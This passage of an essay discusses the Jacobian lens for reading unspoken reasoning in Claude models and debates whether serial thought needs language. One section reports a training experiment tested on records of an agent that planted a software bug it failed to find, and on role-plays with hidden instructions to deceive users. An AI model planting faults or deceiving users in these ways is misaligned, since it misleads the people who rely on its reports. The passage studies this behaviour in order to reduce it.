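A model that writes only dots, or nothing, may still have something like words in its hidden states. The logit lens reveals some at filler positions and in continuous thoughts, but it is a crude tool. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced a better one, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, and used it to study what Anthropic's Claude models compute without writing it down.

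### The Jacobian lens and the J-space

The logit lens assumes that a direction in the hidden state means the same thing at every layer. This works fairly well near the top of the model and badly lower down. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, instead measures how a change in a hidden state affects the words that come later. If a researcher nudges a hidden state slightly in some direction, "spider" might become a little more likely, either as the next word or further on. In a single text, this could be an accident of the context. If it happens on average across many texts, the direction generally tends to make the model output "spider".

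For each layer *l*, the researchers calculate

*J*(*l*) = average of ∂*h*(top, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*l*, *t*), over many texts and all positions *t* and *t*′ with *t*′ ≥ *t*

The term being averaged is a Jacobian, a table of how much each number in the top hidden state at position *t*′ changes per small change in each number in the hidden state at layer *l* and position *t*. The average covers 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. To read a hidden state *h*, the researchers multiply it by *J*(*l*) and convert the result into scores for words, as the model does at the top layer. The logit lens is the same method without the multiplication by *J*(*l*).

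The calculation gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer, called its J-lens vector. There are more tokens than dimensions, so a mixture of enough J-lens vectors can produce any hidden state. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the hidden states that a mixture of only a few J-lens vectors can produce, usually at most 25 and with no negative amounts. The J-space part of a hidden state is the nearest such mixture. The same numbers carry both this part and the rest of the hidden state, and the J-space part never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in the hidden states.

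In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the readings make sense from about 38% to 92% of the way up the layers. Above that range, they mostly show the next word. Below it, they are mostly noise, either because the lower layers contain nothing the model could put into words or because the lens fails there.

### Arithmetic behind a copied sentence

In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine" at higher layers and "seven" at still higher ones. In the last few layers, it showed the rest of "crookedly". The model wrote only the sentence about the painting.

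When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out a longer sum, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, three values reached the top of the list in turn: 21 about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. The steps happen in sequence, but all within one forward pass, as with the equations that DeepSeek V3 solved over dots.

To test whether the model uses such values, the researchers measured how much of two J-lens vectors a hidden state contained, then exchanged the two amounts and left the rest of the hidden state unchanged. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

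On 50 questions of this kind, each with one unspoken step, the swap produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has worked out the number. This is evidence against the swap changing the answer directly, which could happen if the vector for "spider" already contained some of the vector for "eight".

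These swaps show that J-lens vectors matter, but other parts of the hidden state might matter just as much. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues obtained a vector for each concept without using the lens. For example, they recorded the hidden state after "Tell me about" followed by the concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into its J-space part and the remainder, and swapped one or the other. In the first row of the table, the model had to name an item it had thought of, such as a sport. A swap succeeded if the new item was among the model's five most likely outputs. In the second row, the new answer had to be the most likely output.

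| Task | J-space part's share of the variance | Swap the J-space part | Swap the remainder | Swap the remainder, with the concept's J-space part held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the item | 6–7% | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Answer a question with one unspoken step | 10–15% | 61% | 28% | 6% |

The first row is not very surprising, because the lens selects directions by their effect on the model's output. The second row is better evidence, since the concept that the researchers swapped never appears in the output. The remainder makes up most of the vector but has less than half the effect. Most of that effect disappears when the J-space part can't change, so the remainder seems to work mainly by altering the J-space part at later layers.

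One J-lens vector can also serve several purposes. Replacing the "France" vector with the "China" vector changed Sonnet 4.5's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, similar swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and worst for number words. Either the model does some work with small numbers outside the J-space, or its vectors for numbers don't line up with the tokens.

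### A partial replication

Anthropic invited several outside experts to respond to the paper and published their replies as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). One of the experts, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, and two colleagues repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model.

They found similar but weaker effects for naming an item and for holding a topic in mind while copying. Tests with several languages and with misspelled words also worked. The experiments on arithmetic and planning rhymes failed to replicate, and Nanda thinks a mistake in their set-up or the weaker model could be the cause. On questions with an unspoken step, swapping the intermediate concept had some effect, but swapping the answer always had a larger one. The model may therefore have taken a shortcut. If the vector for "Paris"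 is roughly the vector for "France" plus a direction for "capital city", the model can arrive at Paris without first working out that the country is France.

Nanda is nevertheless convinced that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the J-lens gives an approximate view of it. He finds the arithmetic result in Opus 4.5 especially persuasive, because the values appear in the right order and a method that doesn't use the lens finds them at the same layers. He is less sure about the finer details, which may not hold for other models.

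### What the model does without silent words

Much of a model's computation doesn't depend on the J-space, even when the J-space holds the same information in word-like form. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then answered "French" when asked what language a passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

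In another experiment, the model continued text with lines of a fixed width, which requires keeping track of how many characters are in a line. It broke the lines in about the right place. While it did so, the lens showed no numbers, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the J-space, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model can evidently use a count that isn't in word-like form, and it forms a word-like version when asked about the count.

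The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. With the widest band, accuracy on questions with an unspoken step fell almost to zero. Sonnet 4.5 also became worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at translating, summarising and writing sonnets. It was still about as good as before at classifying sentiment, answering multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage.

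On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, removing the J-space vectors hurt the model's performance much more when it answered immediately than when it wrote out its working. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that written steps hold intermediate results that the J-space would otherwise hold. If so, silent and written reasoning are partly interchangeable, although a silent chain has to fit into one forward pass.

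### Changing behaviour by training an answer that nobody requests

If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, then changing what it would say in a situation might change what it does there, even if it never says it. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Haiku 4.5 with a method they call counterfactual reflection training:

1. They collected partial records of the model at work on 10,000 tasks, each cut off at a random point.
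2. At the cut, they added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. The model wrote a reply based on 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave.
4. They removed the principles and trained the model to write that reply from the record and the question alone. They did not train it on any of the actions in the record.

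Nobody interrupted the model or asked it to reflect during the tests. One test used 27 records in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and planted one itself, and the model had to summarise the agent's progress. The other used 100 role-plays with hidden instructions to mislead the user, for example by exaggerating a legal risk to earn a larger fee. Another language model scored the replies from 0 for open disclosure to 1 for full deception.

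After the training, the lens showed more words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" while the model read the test prompts. The researchers then removed the vectors for these words, 176 in one test and 63 in the other, to see whether the improvement depended on them.

| Test | Before training | After training | Before training, vectors removed | After training, vectors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
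| Planted bugs | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instructions | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

In the planted-bug test, removing the vectors undid most of the improvement but made no difference to the untrained model. This is good evidence that the new word-like states were responsible. The other test is less clear, because removing the vectors made the untrained model more deceptive too.

Nanda likes the method but thinks it provides little support for the paper's main claims, since other theories of how models work could also have led to it. When a model writes a reflection, it attends to the hidden states at earlier positions, so training it on the reflection also changes how it computes those states. That should change its behaviour somewhat even if the model has no special set of word-like states.

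### Is it a workspace?

The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. On this theory, the brain consists of many specialised processors that work in parallel, and people become conscious of information when the brain broadcasts it to all these processors. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the version of the theory that describes how neurons do this.

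Dehaene and Naccache, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, call the discovery of the J-space a landmark in consciousness research. They compare the J-space's wide influence to what Dennett called "fame in the brain", the image he later preferred to the Joycean machine. Anthropic's summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), reports that far more of the network's components connect to J-space patterns than to ordinary ones, in some places about a hundred times as many.

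Dehaene and Naccache see the transformer's lack of recurrence as a key difference from the brain, where loops between regions can keep a thought active. In a transformer, the J-space broadcasts its contents to later layers and positions but not back to earlier layers. They allow that this may be partly offset because successive layers can carry out steps in sequence, as in the sums above, and each written token starts another pass. Gurnee and colleagues make the same comparison and add that a model can continue a computation for more steps than it has layers only by writing something down, whereas a person can go on developing a thought without words. Looped transformers and continuous thoughts remove that restriction, but the results from Claude don't involve either method.

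Dehaene and Naccache also noticed that the lens readings are "spiky", with a few tokens scoring far above the rest. They would expect this of a continuous system that imitates discrete symbols. In their view, the human workspace acquired a symbolic language of thought during evolution, which made language, mathematics and music possible. But a few high scores don't show that the model combines those tokens by rules.

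Another experiment offers better evidence of discreteness. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the name of a country in a sentence with a mixture of the input vectors for two countries. As they varied the mixture, the hidden state changed smoothly in the lower layers. From about 38% of the way up the model, where the lens starts to work, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. Similarly, in soft thinking, a mixture of two words soon turned into the more likely one. The experiment suggests that a model trained on ordinary text will not readily represent two such alternatives at once in the middle layers.

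The J-space can hold several things at once, but not many unrelated ones. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the J-space held about six of them at any comma, counting all layers together, and only one or two in any single layer. When the list contained animals, nearly all the animals soon appeared, including some the model had not yet read. Gurnee and colleagues infer that the model was representing the category rather than storing each word.

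Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, who study consciousness in AI, distinguish three claims that the word "workspace" can cover. The weakest is that some representations are available for reasoning and report, and they think the paper gives strong evidence for this. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, in which the current contents influence what enters next. The sums support this, but representations might also be available for unrelated reasons, some because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with stories. The strongest claim is that the stream connects separate modules, as it does in the brain according to global workspace theory. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown Claude has such modules.

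According to AXR Lab's *Anthropic's Global Workvibes Theory*, the critic Erik Hoel objects that the paper drops most requirements for a workspace except those that naturally come with being reportable. This is a fair criticism of the label "workspace", but it has less force against the results on unspoken steps, because a representation could influence what a model says about itself without playing any part in its reasoning. Hoel also points out that the older logit lens already finds much of the same structure, which Gurnee and colleagues concede. The new lens is therefore less of a breakthrough, but the findings also don't depend entirely on it.

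### From "can become a word" to "is made of words"

A state that a model can put into words doesn't have to be made of words. The J-lens identifies a hidden state by the words it would tend to produce, just as we can identify a pianist's readiness to play a C by the note it would produce, even though the readiness isn't a sound.

The lens would also produce words whether or not the model's states consisted of them, because it has only one vector for each token. It can't represent a phrase like "prompt injection" except as two separate tokens, and it misses any concept that the vocabulary doesn't cover. The informative result is that this small word-related part of the hidden state has so much influence on reasoning, since the experiments could have shown that it had hardly any.

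In some cases, the J-lens vector seems to represent a meaning that several words share. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model in Chinese for the opposite of "small". The lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer, 大. When they replaced the English words' vectors with those of "long" and "longer", the model answered 长, the Chinese for "long". The model used the vector as a concept and found the Chinese word for it. If the vector had represented only an English word to be written later, one would expect the answer in English. Nanda cautions that English words could top the readings just because their vectors are slightly larger, so the readings don't show that the model thinks in English.

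In other cases, the model needs a particular word. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight" before Sonnet 4.5 had written any of the next line, which ended in "the coming fight". Replacing "fight" with "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the planned word also influenced the word before it. A concept shared by "fight" and "battle" would not have been enough, because "battle" doesn't rhyme with "night". Even here, though, the plan is carried by a vector that represents the word, not by the word itself.

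Butlin and colleagues suggest that the J-space may only approximate the model's real workspace, which they call the W-space. The vocabulary has separate tokens for "Dog", "DOG" and the French "chien", while the W-space might have a single representation for all of them. It might also have different representations for a dog that does something and a dog that something happens to. That distinction would be a step towards syntax, but the J-lens couldn't detect it. A reading of "spider", "legs" and "eight" shows which concepts are present but not how they are related.

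Nanda's colleagues found a possible example of a concept that the lens can show only if the model's vocabulary has a token for it. Qwen has single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean", and the lens showed these tokens when the model read puns, lines of poetry and other ambiguous text. Pushing the hidden states away from these tokens made the model less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. The result is preliminary, and Nanda can't yet rule out that the intervention simply disrupted the model. He suspects that models with mainly English vocabularies have similar states but no single token for the lens to show.

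Nanda's best guess for why the useful states line up with words at all is that models use the same concept for many purposes, including saying it. In another of his hypotheses, many parts of a network need to read and write the concept "basketball", and they can use any direction as long as they all use the same one. The direction that leads to the word is an obvious candidate because training keeps reinforcing it. Gurnee and colleagues similarly point out that a language model can only produce tokens, so storing results in a form close to tokens is convenient. They predict that models that also generate images could develop a visual part of the workspace.

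On any of these explanations, the important link is to the model's output, which happens to be language. A small transformer trained only to search graphs would presumably have directions tied to the names of nodes, and one trained on mazes would have directions tied to squares. A similar lens would let us read their states, but the states would not be linguistic in any interesting sense.

Claude's J-space is clearly linguistic in two of the five senses of the term, because it comes from training on language and people can translate much of it into words. It also behaves somewhat like a set of discrete symbols, at least when the model has to choose between two countries. Nobody has yet shown that it has syntax, and vectors rather than words carry its content. So a language model's silent computation can contain a lot of word-related content without being an unwritten sentence.

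### Models trained to reason in vectors

The results on Claude all come from a model that scores every possible word at the end of each forward pass. A model with continuous thoughts runs several passes without choosing a word, so there is less to keep its intermediate results in a form close to words. Nanda warns that if developers trained a model heavily on this kind of reasoning, its states could drift away from recognisable language, and tools like the J-lens might stop working.

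Existing models provide only a weak test of this. Dilgren and Wiegreffe could often read arithmetic steps in the thoughts of Coconut and CODI, but both models had learned from written solutions. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) examines a similar question, whether the workspace persists in looped models.

The lens could be extended to continuous thoughts. A small change in one thought affects the next, and eventually the words of the answer, so one can calculate its average effect. But a vector might prepare the next thought in a way that affects the answer differently in each problem. Those effects would largely cancel out in the average, so the lens would find no words in the vector even though the model depends on it.

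Developers could also deliberately keep the thoughts close to language. In *J-CoT*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) object that existing methods pass on the whole hidden vector without selecting what the next step needs, and they propose carrying the chain of thought in the J-space instead. If such a system worked, it would show that word-related vectors are enough for reasoning in several passes, but not that they are necessary. To test whether they are, researchers would need a model trained extensively on reasoning in vectors, with no written solutions to imitate. They could then remove the J-space part of each thought and check whether the later steps were still correct.

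## Must a serial virtual machine use language?

Such an experiment could show whether one trained model needs word-related states. Dennett's account suggests a much broader claim, that any system with parallel hardware needs language in order to think in sequence. The case for it has four premises:

1. Parallel hardware does not sustain long chains of dependent steps by itself.
2. If a system with parallel hardware does follow such chains, it must be running a serial machine that something installed on it.
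3. Only language, which people learn from others and then turn on themselves, can install such a machine.
4. The machine keeps running on whatever installed it.

If all four premises are true, a serial virtual machine always runs on language. Without the last premise, which is easy to overlook, the argument shows only that language has to come before the machine, which might later run without it.

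### How much of this Dennett claimed

The argument is a reconstruction, and Dennett himself claimed less. In his précis, he writes that the activity of so many specialists at once is "not bedlam only because" design imposes some order on them. But he counts part of that design as innate, and he says that language carries most of the cultural part, not all of it. This is hard to reconcile with the premise that only language could impose that order.

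He also writes that memes shape a brain's tendencies, "thereby turning it into a mind". This is a bold claim about how people came to have minds, but it leaves open whether something else could have had the same effect. His 1992 endnote about thinking about one's own know-how comes closest to the stronger claim. But there he requires only that people have learned a language, not that they are using it, and this contradicts the fourth premise.

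Critics tend to describe the view more starkly. Patricia Churchland (1995), in *Can Neurobiology Teach us Anything about Consciousness?*, sceptically summarises it as the idea that people create a "consciousness virtual machine" by acquiring a language and learning to speak silently to themselves. Her summary, too, is about how the machine gets started.

Dennett thought self-directed talk mattered, and a passage from *Consciousness Explained*, quoted in Paul Churchland's *Neurophilosophy at Work* (2007), helps explain why. Dennett asks why the Joycean machine should be conscious when a von Neumann computer isn't. He answers that engineers wired the computer from the outset with efficient links between its parts, so it never had to perceive its own workings. The Joycean machine, he says, is "visible" and "audible" to itself because the brain perceives it with much of the same machinery it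 uses to perceive the outside world.

On this account, a serial machine doesn't need language in general, since every ordinary computer is a serial machine. People had to talk to themselves because evolution had not provided the links they needed. If engineers or training can provide such links in a network, the network doesn't have this reason to use language.

### Sequence from recurrence

Paul Churchland rejects the idea that parallel hardware needs a serial machine installed on it. In *Catching Consciousness in a Recurrent Net*, a chapter of the same book, he argues that the brain's wiring is enough.

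His argument depends on the difference between feedforward and recurrent networks. In a feedforward network, signals travel only from input to output, and the same input always produces the same response. A recurrent network also has pathways that carry signals back to earlier layers, so a middle layer receives new input together with a processed version of its own activity from a moment earlier.

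According to Churchland, these return pathways give a network a short-term memory, because information can circulate for a while. They also let it represent a changing scene, such as a running animal, as a path through its possible states, whereas a feedforward network can only respond to separate snapshots. The network can also stay active without any input, which he connects with daydreaming. The brains of people and other animals have such pathways, so he concludes that these brains can handle sequences "right out of the box".

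A single forward pass through a transformer is feedforward, whereas writing tokens, looping and feeding back vectors all send results back through the network. Churchland puts a purely feedforward network's potential to simulate a von Neumann machine at zero. That is slightly too strong, because a model with 60 layers can carry out a chain of up to 60 steps, though no more. The first premise is therefore true of a single forward pass but false of networks that feed results back, since they are parallel hardware too.

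Recurrence makes a long chain possible but does not ensure that the network computes anything useful along it. In one failed training attempt, the looped model Huginn learned to ignore the result of its previous loop. Most of Churchland's examples also involve following a sequence from outside, such as a tune, where each note arrives whether or not the listener has predicted it, whereas someone working out a sum has to produce each step from the last. Churchland does mention recurrent networks that other researchers trained to add multi-digit numbers, which is closer to what the argument requires. He also agrees that training determines which sequences a network ends up with, so he and Dennett both need learning to explain a skill like long division.

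Experiments on people suggest that the brain puts some decisions in sequence even when the task involves no words. When someone has to respond to two signals in rapid succession, the second response is delayed. *The Brain's Router* (Zylberberg, Fernández Slezak and colleagues, 2010) explains that perception and movement for the two tasks can overlap, but the decisions between perception and movement happen one at a time, at 100 to 500 milliseconds per step. The paper reproduces this delay in a network of simulated neurons, none of which represent words. A "router" connects the senses to the possible responses, and other neurons open only the connections that the current task needs. These task-setting neurons inhibit one another, so the second decision waits while a memory buffer holds its signal.

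This is evidence of serial order but not of serial depth, because the second response doesn't use the result of the first. The human participants also learned from spoken or written instructions which task to do first, so language may have helped them set up the routine.

A later model includes steps that do depend on one another. In *A neuronal device for the control of multi-step computations* (2013), Zylberberg, Paz and colleagues designed neural circuits that can assign a value to a variable, check whether two variables have the same value, and retrieve a value for use elsewhere in the network. Together, the circuits could do simplified arithmetic and solve puzzles about rearranging blocks. This shows one way neurons could run a multi-step procedure without words, but it doesn't show that the brain works this way or how it would learn to.

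### Virtual adders and literal ones

Churchland also objects to the word "virtual". In his view, a recurrent network that has learned to add is a literal adder, because training has turned the network itself into a device that adds rather than one that runs an adding program. He argues that a brain cannot download software, since it has no stored programs or memory registers, and that a von Neumann machine is a general-purpose way of organising hardware rather than a piece of software. He says Dennett's explanation makes literal sense only if the brain was a von Neumann machine to begin with.

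Part of this objection fails. The program that lets a laptop play old console games is software, yet it imitates a general-purpose organisation of hardware. The underlying machine does not have to be serial either, since the one-instruction computer runs stored programs on the parallel layers of a transformer. Churchland makes a stronger point when he asks how a brain could load such a program. He points out that acquiring a theory takes months or years of practice and changes a vast number of connections between neurons. A student who takes a perfect copy of Newton's laws into an exam will still fail without practice. Hearing the right sentences is therefore not enough to install a skill, even if language helps.

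The router model suggests a partial answer, because it switches between tasks without changing any connections. Its task-setting neurons only select which existing routes to open. But the researchers wired every route in advance and gave the network just two tasks, so the model cannot load a new routine.

Dennett and Churchland argued about this for years. Shannon Densmore and Dennett defended the idea in *The Virtues of Virtual Machines* (1999), and Churchland responded in the same journal issue with *Densmore and Dennett on virtual machines and consciousness* (1999). In a later chapter, Churchland still asked Dennett to drop the virtual von Neumann machine "and all the metaphors associated with it", and Dennett was still defending software layers in the brain in 2018.

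Churchland and Dennett agreed about much else. Churchland praises Dennett for explaining consciousness by what the brain does with its representations rather than by what they are about. In *Two Steps Closer on Consciousness* (2012, first printed in 2005), Dennett describes them both as materialists who differ "only over where the main chance lies for progress". He says their purely philosophical disagreements are arguably matters of emphasis, but his examples concern everyday talk about beliefs and desires, not virtual machines.

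### Is a loop a virtual machine?

The console program suggests three criteria for a virtual machine:

- **It has states and operations of its own.** The console has its simulated memory and its instructions.
- **Its states make a difference.** If someone changes the number of lives stored in the simulated memory, the game continues as the console's rules predict.
- **It does not depend on particular hardware.** The same console can run on a laptop or a phone, and the laptop can run other machines.

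A neural network meets all three criteria relative to the chips it runs on. It has layers and hidden states, changing a hidden state can change the answer, and the same network can run on different chips. So "virtual" is relative to some lower level, and the question for Dennett's hypothesis is whether another virtual machine runs on the network.

The loop in a looped transformer is not such a machine, because we can describe it using only the hidden states, the block of layers and the number of repetitions, which are all part of the description of the network as its engineers built it. An engineer could even replace 32 loops of Huginn's four-layer block with a stack of 32 copies, all with the same weights, and get the same output.

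A routine that runs through the loop is a better candidate. In the earlier example of the numbered boxes, the model starts at box 3 and follows the numbers for four hops, through 7, 1 and 6 to 4. The routine's state is the current box, and its operation is looking up the number inside. If a researcher changes the 7 to a 5 after the first loop, the remaining hops should lead through 3 and 7 to 1, so the answer should change from 4 to 1. The routine also doesn't depend on this particular network, since an ordinary transformer with a separate layer for each hop can carry it out, and so can a person with eight real boxes.

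Churchland could reply that this network is a literal pointer-follower, just as his trained networks are literal adders. That seems right if following pointers is all it can do. It is harder to describe a network this way if it can run many routines with the same weights, as a large language model does when it adds numbers after one prompt and translates a poem after another. Buckner relates this to Paul Smolensky's proposal in the 1980s that a neural network could run a slow, serial rule-interpreter as a virtual machine on top of its fast pattern-matching, with sentences as the program. Buckner compares those sentences to the instructions that developers now put in a chatbot's prompt.

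Smolensky's programs consist of language, but a program can also be rows of numbers, as in the one-instruction computer, or a table, as in the pointer-follower. None of the three criteria involves words, so a machine can meet them all without using any.

It is much less clear whether trained looped models run virtual machines of this kind. The best sign so far is that the looped block trained on problems with up to 12 hops could solve some longer ones. Researchers could confirm that they do with a swap test like the one for continuous thoughts, but they would first have to identify the state the model carries from loop to loop, which they cannot yet do reliably in Huginn.

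### People who reason without language

The human evidence bears most directly on the premise that the machine keeps running on language. Severe aphasia, usually caused by a stroke, can take away most of a person's ability to understand and produce words and grammar. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews many cases of people with this condition who could still solve mathematical problems, plan, reason about causes and work out what someone else believes. Similarly, brain scans of healthy people show that the areas that respond to spoken, written and signed language are largely inactive when people do arithmetic, solve logic problems or read computer code.

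Michalowski's *Separating logic and language* describes a newer experiment in which Hope Kean, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues tested whether people can discover abstract rules without language. Two people with severe aphasia after strokes saw pairs of number lists and had to find the rule that turned one list into the other, such as reversing the order or removing numbers above a certain value. They then had to apply the rule to new lists. They did as well as a control group and could explain the rules with gestures or sketches.

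The same researchers, Michalowski reports, also scanned healthy adults who had to say what followed from if-then statements. In one problem, they were told that a ball was big if it was red, and that it was red, and were asked about its size. Working out the conclusion did not engage the language areas, although the problem was in words. This result is useful for the comparison with language models because it shows that a problem posed in words can be solved in another form.

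Other studies seem to suggest that reasoning depends on language. Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, report that people with worse aphasia tend to do worse on complex reasoning tests, such as sorting cards by a rule they have to discover or completing visual patterns. But Fedorenko and colleagues note that the language areas lie close to areas that support reasoning, so a large stroke can easily damage both. Some people with severe aphasia also do well on these tasks, which should be impossible if language were necessary for them. The correlation is still compatible with language making reasoning easier.

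It's less certain how far the evidence extends to long chains of dependent steps, because reversing a list takes only a few. According to Michalowski, people with aphasia may still play chess, solve sudoku puzzles and manage the family finances, all of which can require much longer chains. However, these are everyday observations in which nobody counted the steps.

Adults with aphasia also used language for years before their strokes, and they might have needed it to build the routines they now run without it. Their abilities are therefore strong evidence that the machine can keep running without language, but almost no evidence that it can be installed without language.

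The better evidence on that question comes from deaf children whose hearing parents don't know a sign language. Some of these children have little or no access to any language for years. Fedorenko and colleagues report that people who grew up this way can still learn mathematics, reason about relations and build causal chains, though some kinds of reasoning develop late. They add that babies who cannot yet speak also solve problems without language, as do crows, elephants, and cephalopods such as octopuses.

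These cases are less clear-cut than those of aphasia. Little exposure to language is still some exposure, and people who learn mathematics may have acquired some language before they do so. Deaf children grow up among people whose routines they can watch and copy, so their abilities are compatible with Dennett's claim that culture installs the machine. An octopus that opens a jar may not be following a long chain of steps.

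Words may also help thinking develop. Children and other primates do better on certain problems about relations after learning a word or symbol for a concept such as "same". In one kind of experiment, children do better when the researcher calls the larger of two objects "daddy" and the smaller one "baby", which draws their attention to size. These results suggest that labels can speed up learning, but they don't show that children need labels to learn to reason.

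Having language is not enough for reasoning either. Fedorenko and colleagues cite genetic conditions such as Williams syndrome, in which people have intellectual disabilities but nearly typical language. So if language does install a serial machine, other parts of the brain must also contribute a good deal.

The premise that only language can install a serial machine is false for artificial systems. People set the weights of the one-instruction computer by hand, and small transformers have learned step-by-step tasks from numbers or graphs. The premise could still be true of human brains, as a claim about biology and history.

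### Words as anchors

Language might be useful to a serial thinker without being necessary. Buckner takes one version of this idea from the philosopher Andy Clark, who compares words to mangrove seeds. A mangrove can take root in shallow water, and its roots then trap soil until an island forms. Similarly, a child might first learn a label and only later gather experiences around it. The label gives the child something stable to return to while the concept is still vague.

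Clark's list of what language does for thought also includes helping people rehearse things to remember them, direct their attention, and coordinate plans. He adds that language can overcome limits set by the order in which people learn. Someone who started from the wrong place may never reach a good idea alone, but another person can tell them the idea in a sentence.

The anchor idea fits the child in Dennett's story who repeats "Hot!" before knowing what it means. The label works because it is stable and easy to tell apart from other labels, but a picture or a plastic token could have both properties too. The symbols that researchers teach to other primates, for example, can help them reason without any human language. Language adds a very large stock of such labels, which other people have already found useful.

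### Inner speech as a coordinator

Buckner proposes using a language model as the inner speech of a larger system. The model would also act as a bottleneck that information passes through in sequence, which can keep the separate modules working on the same thing.

He describes Inner Monologue, a robot system from Google that works this way. In a simulated test, a person asks it to move all the blocks into bowls of a different colour. One module describes the scene in English, a language model writes a goal and then a first action, and another module reports in English whether the action succeeded. These reports go into the same text, which the language model reads before choosing the next action. When the researchers made one block too heavy to lift and told the system so, the language model proposed finding a lighter block.

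In another system, Tree of Thoughts, a language model writes several possible next steps, rates them and explores the most promising. In a 2023 test, the system solved 74% of games in which the player must make 24 from four numbers using basic arithmetic, while GPT-4 solved 7.3% without it. Both systems benefit from passing results along in sequence, but neither comparison tests words against another shared format.

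English was convenient for the robot because its modules could already produce or read it. Modules trained together could presumably learn to share vectors instead. In the router model of the brain, the coordinator is a set of neurons that opens and closes connections. Coordinating through language does have one clear advantage, which Buckner mentions. The system can use the same messages to ask a person or another machine for help.

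The evidence that people need inner speech for coordination is mixed. Buckner cites experiments in which adults had to find their bearings by combining geometric information, such as the layout of a room, with other cues, such as the colour of a wall. They did worse while repeating sentences, which suggests that language normally helps to combine the two kinds of information. But Fedorenko and colleagues argue against this proposal because some people with severe aphasia can navigate and do well on every kind of reasoning that researchers have tested. Repeating sentences may use up attention or memory that the task also needs, so the interference doesn't have to come from language itself.

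### Symbols as protection against error

A long chain of steps needs some protection against small errors, and words can provide it. Suppose a system stores a whole number as a continuous quantity, and each step disturbs it by a random amount, typically about 0.1. If nothing corrects these errors, the stored value is typically off by about 1 after 100 steps. Rounding to the nearest whole number then recovers the right one only about 38% of the time.

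If the system instead rounds to the nearest whole number after every step, an error survives only if a single disturbance is larger than 0.5. With normally distributed errors, this happens in about one in 17,000 runs of 100 steps. Rounding is much less effective when the disturbances are larger. If they are typically about 0.2, the chance that all 100 roundings will be right is only 29%. A wrong rounding also stays in the chain, because the system cannot distinguish a wrong whole number from a right one.

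This is a good argument for discrete symbols, but not for words. As Fedorenko and colleagues point out, someone who sees nine objects can reduce the scene to the word "nine", but the digit "9" would do just as well. Some people with severe aphasia can still use such symbols in mathematics, and mathematical reasoning produces no response in the language areas of healthy brains. The language models that learned to reason in 64 abstract tokens came close to the accuracy of written reasoning on one set of mathematics problems, which also suggests that the symbols need not be words.

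Dehaene, Al Roumi and colleagues propose in *Symbols and mental programs* that people have several internal languages of thought, for areas such as mathematics, music and shape. Each divides its area into a small set of symbols and combines them into nested mental programs. They also hypothesize that these languages rely on brain circuits outside the classical language areas. If they are right, human thought has discrete symbols and syntax without relying on the language people speak. That would make it linguistic in one of the five senses, but rounding off errors requires only the symbols, not the rules for combining them.

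A network may not even need a separate set of symbols. Churchland describes how training divides a network's possible states into regions around typical examples, and how the network tends to complete a damaged or partial input to match one of those examples. This can remove small errors, much as rounding does. Something similar may happen in Claude, where a mixture of two countries ended up close to one or the other in the middle layers. A model with continuous thoughts could in principle learn to clean up its vectors this way on every pass, but errors build up in existing models, which suggests that they don't do it well enough.

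Spoken language has protection of this kind because people use it to communicate. Fedorenko and colleagues explain that the sounds of a language are spread well apart, so listeners can identify them despite noise. But other features that suit communication are less useful for storing an exact result. For example, many words have several meanings, which keeps the vocabulary small and works well because listeners can use the context. Kean similarly notes that logic demands a precision that language often lacks. Digits are at least as safe as words for carrying the number 51 from one step to the next.

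## How much of the Joycean analogy remains

If a vector or a digit can carry a result as reliably as a word, a model that stops writing in words can still reason in sequence. But it may no longer resemble the Joycean machine, because seriality was only one of Dennett's five claims. The table compares each way of reasoning with all five.

| Reasoning | Serial | Virtual | Made of language | Acquired by learning and culture | Works by self-stimulation |
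|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written | Yes | Perhaps the learned routine, not the loop | Yes | Yes, from text that people wrote | Yes, through words |
| Dots | Only from layer to layer | No sign of it | No | From text, apparently without teaching | No |
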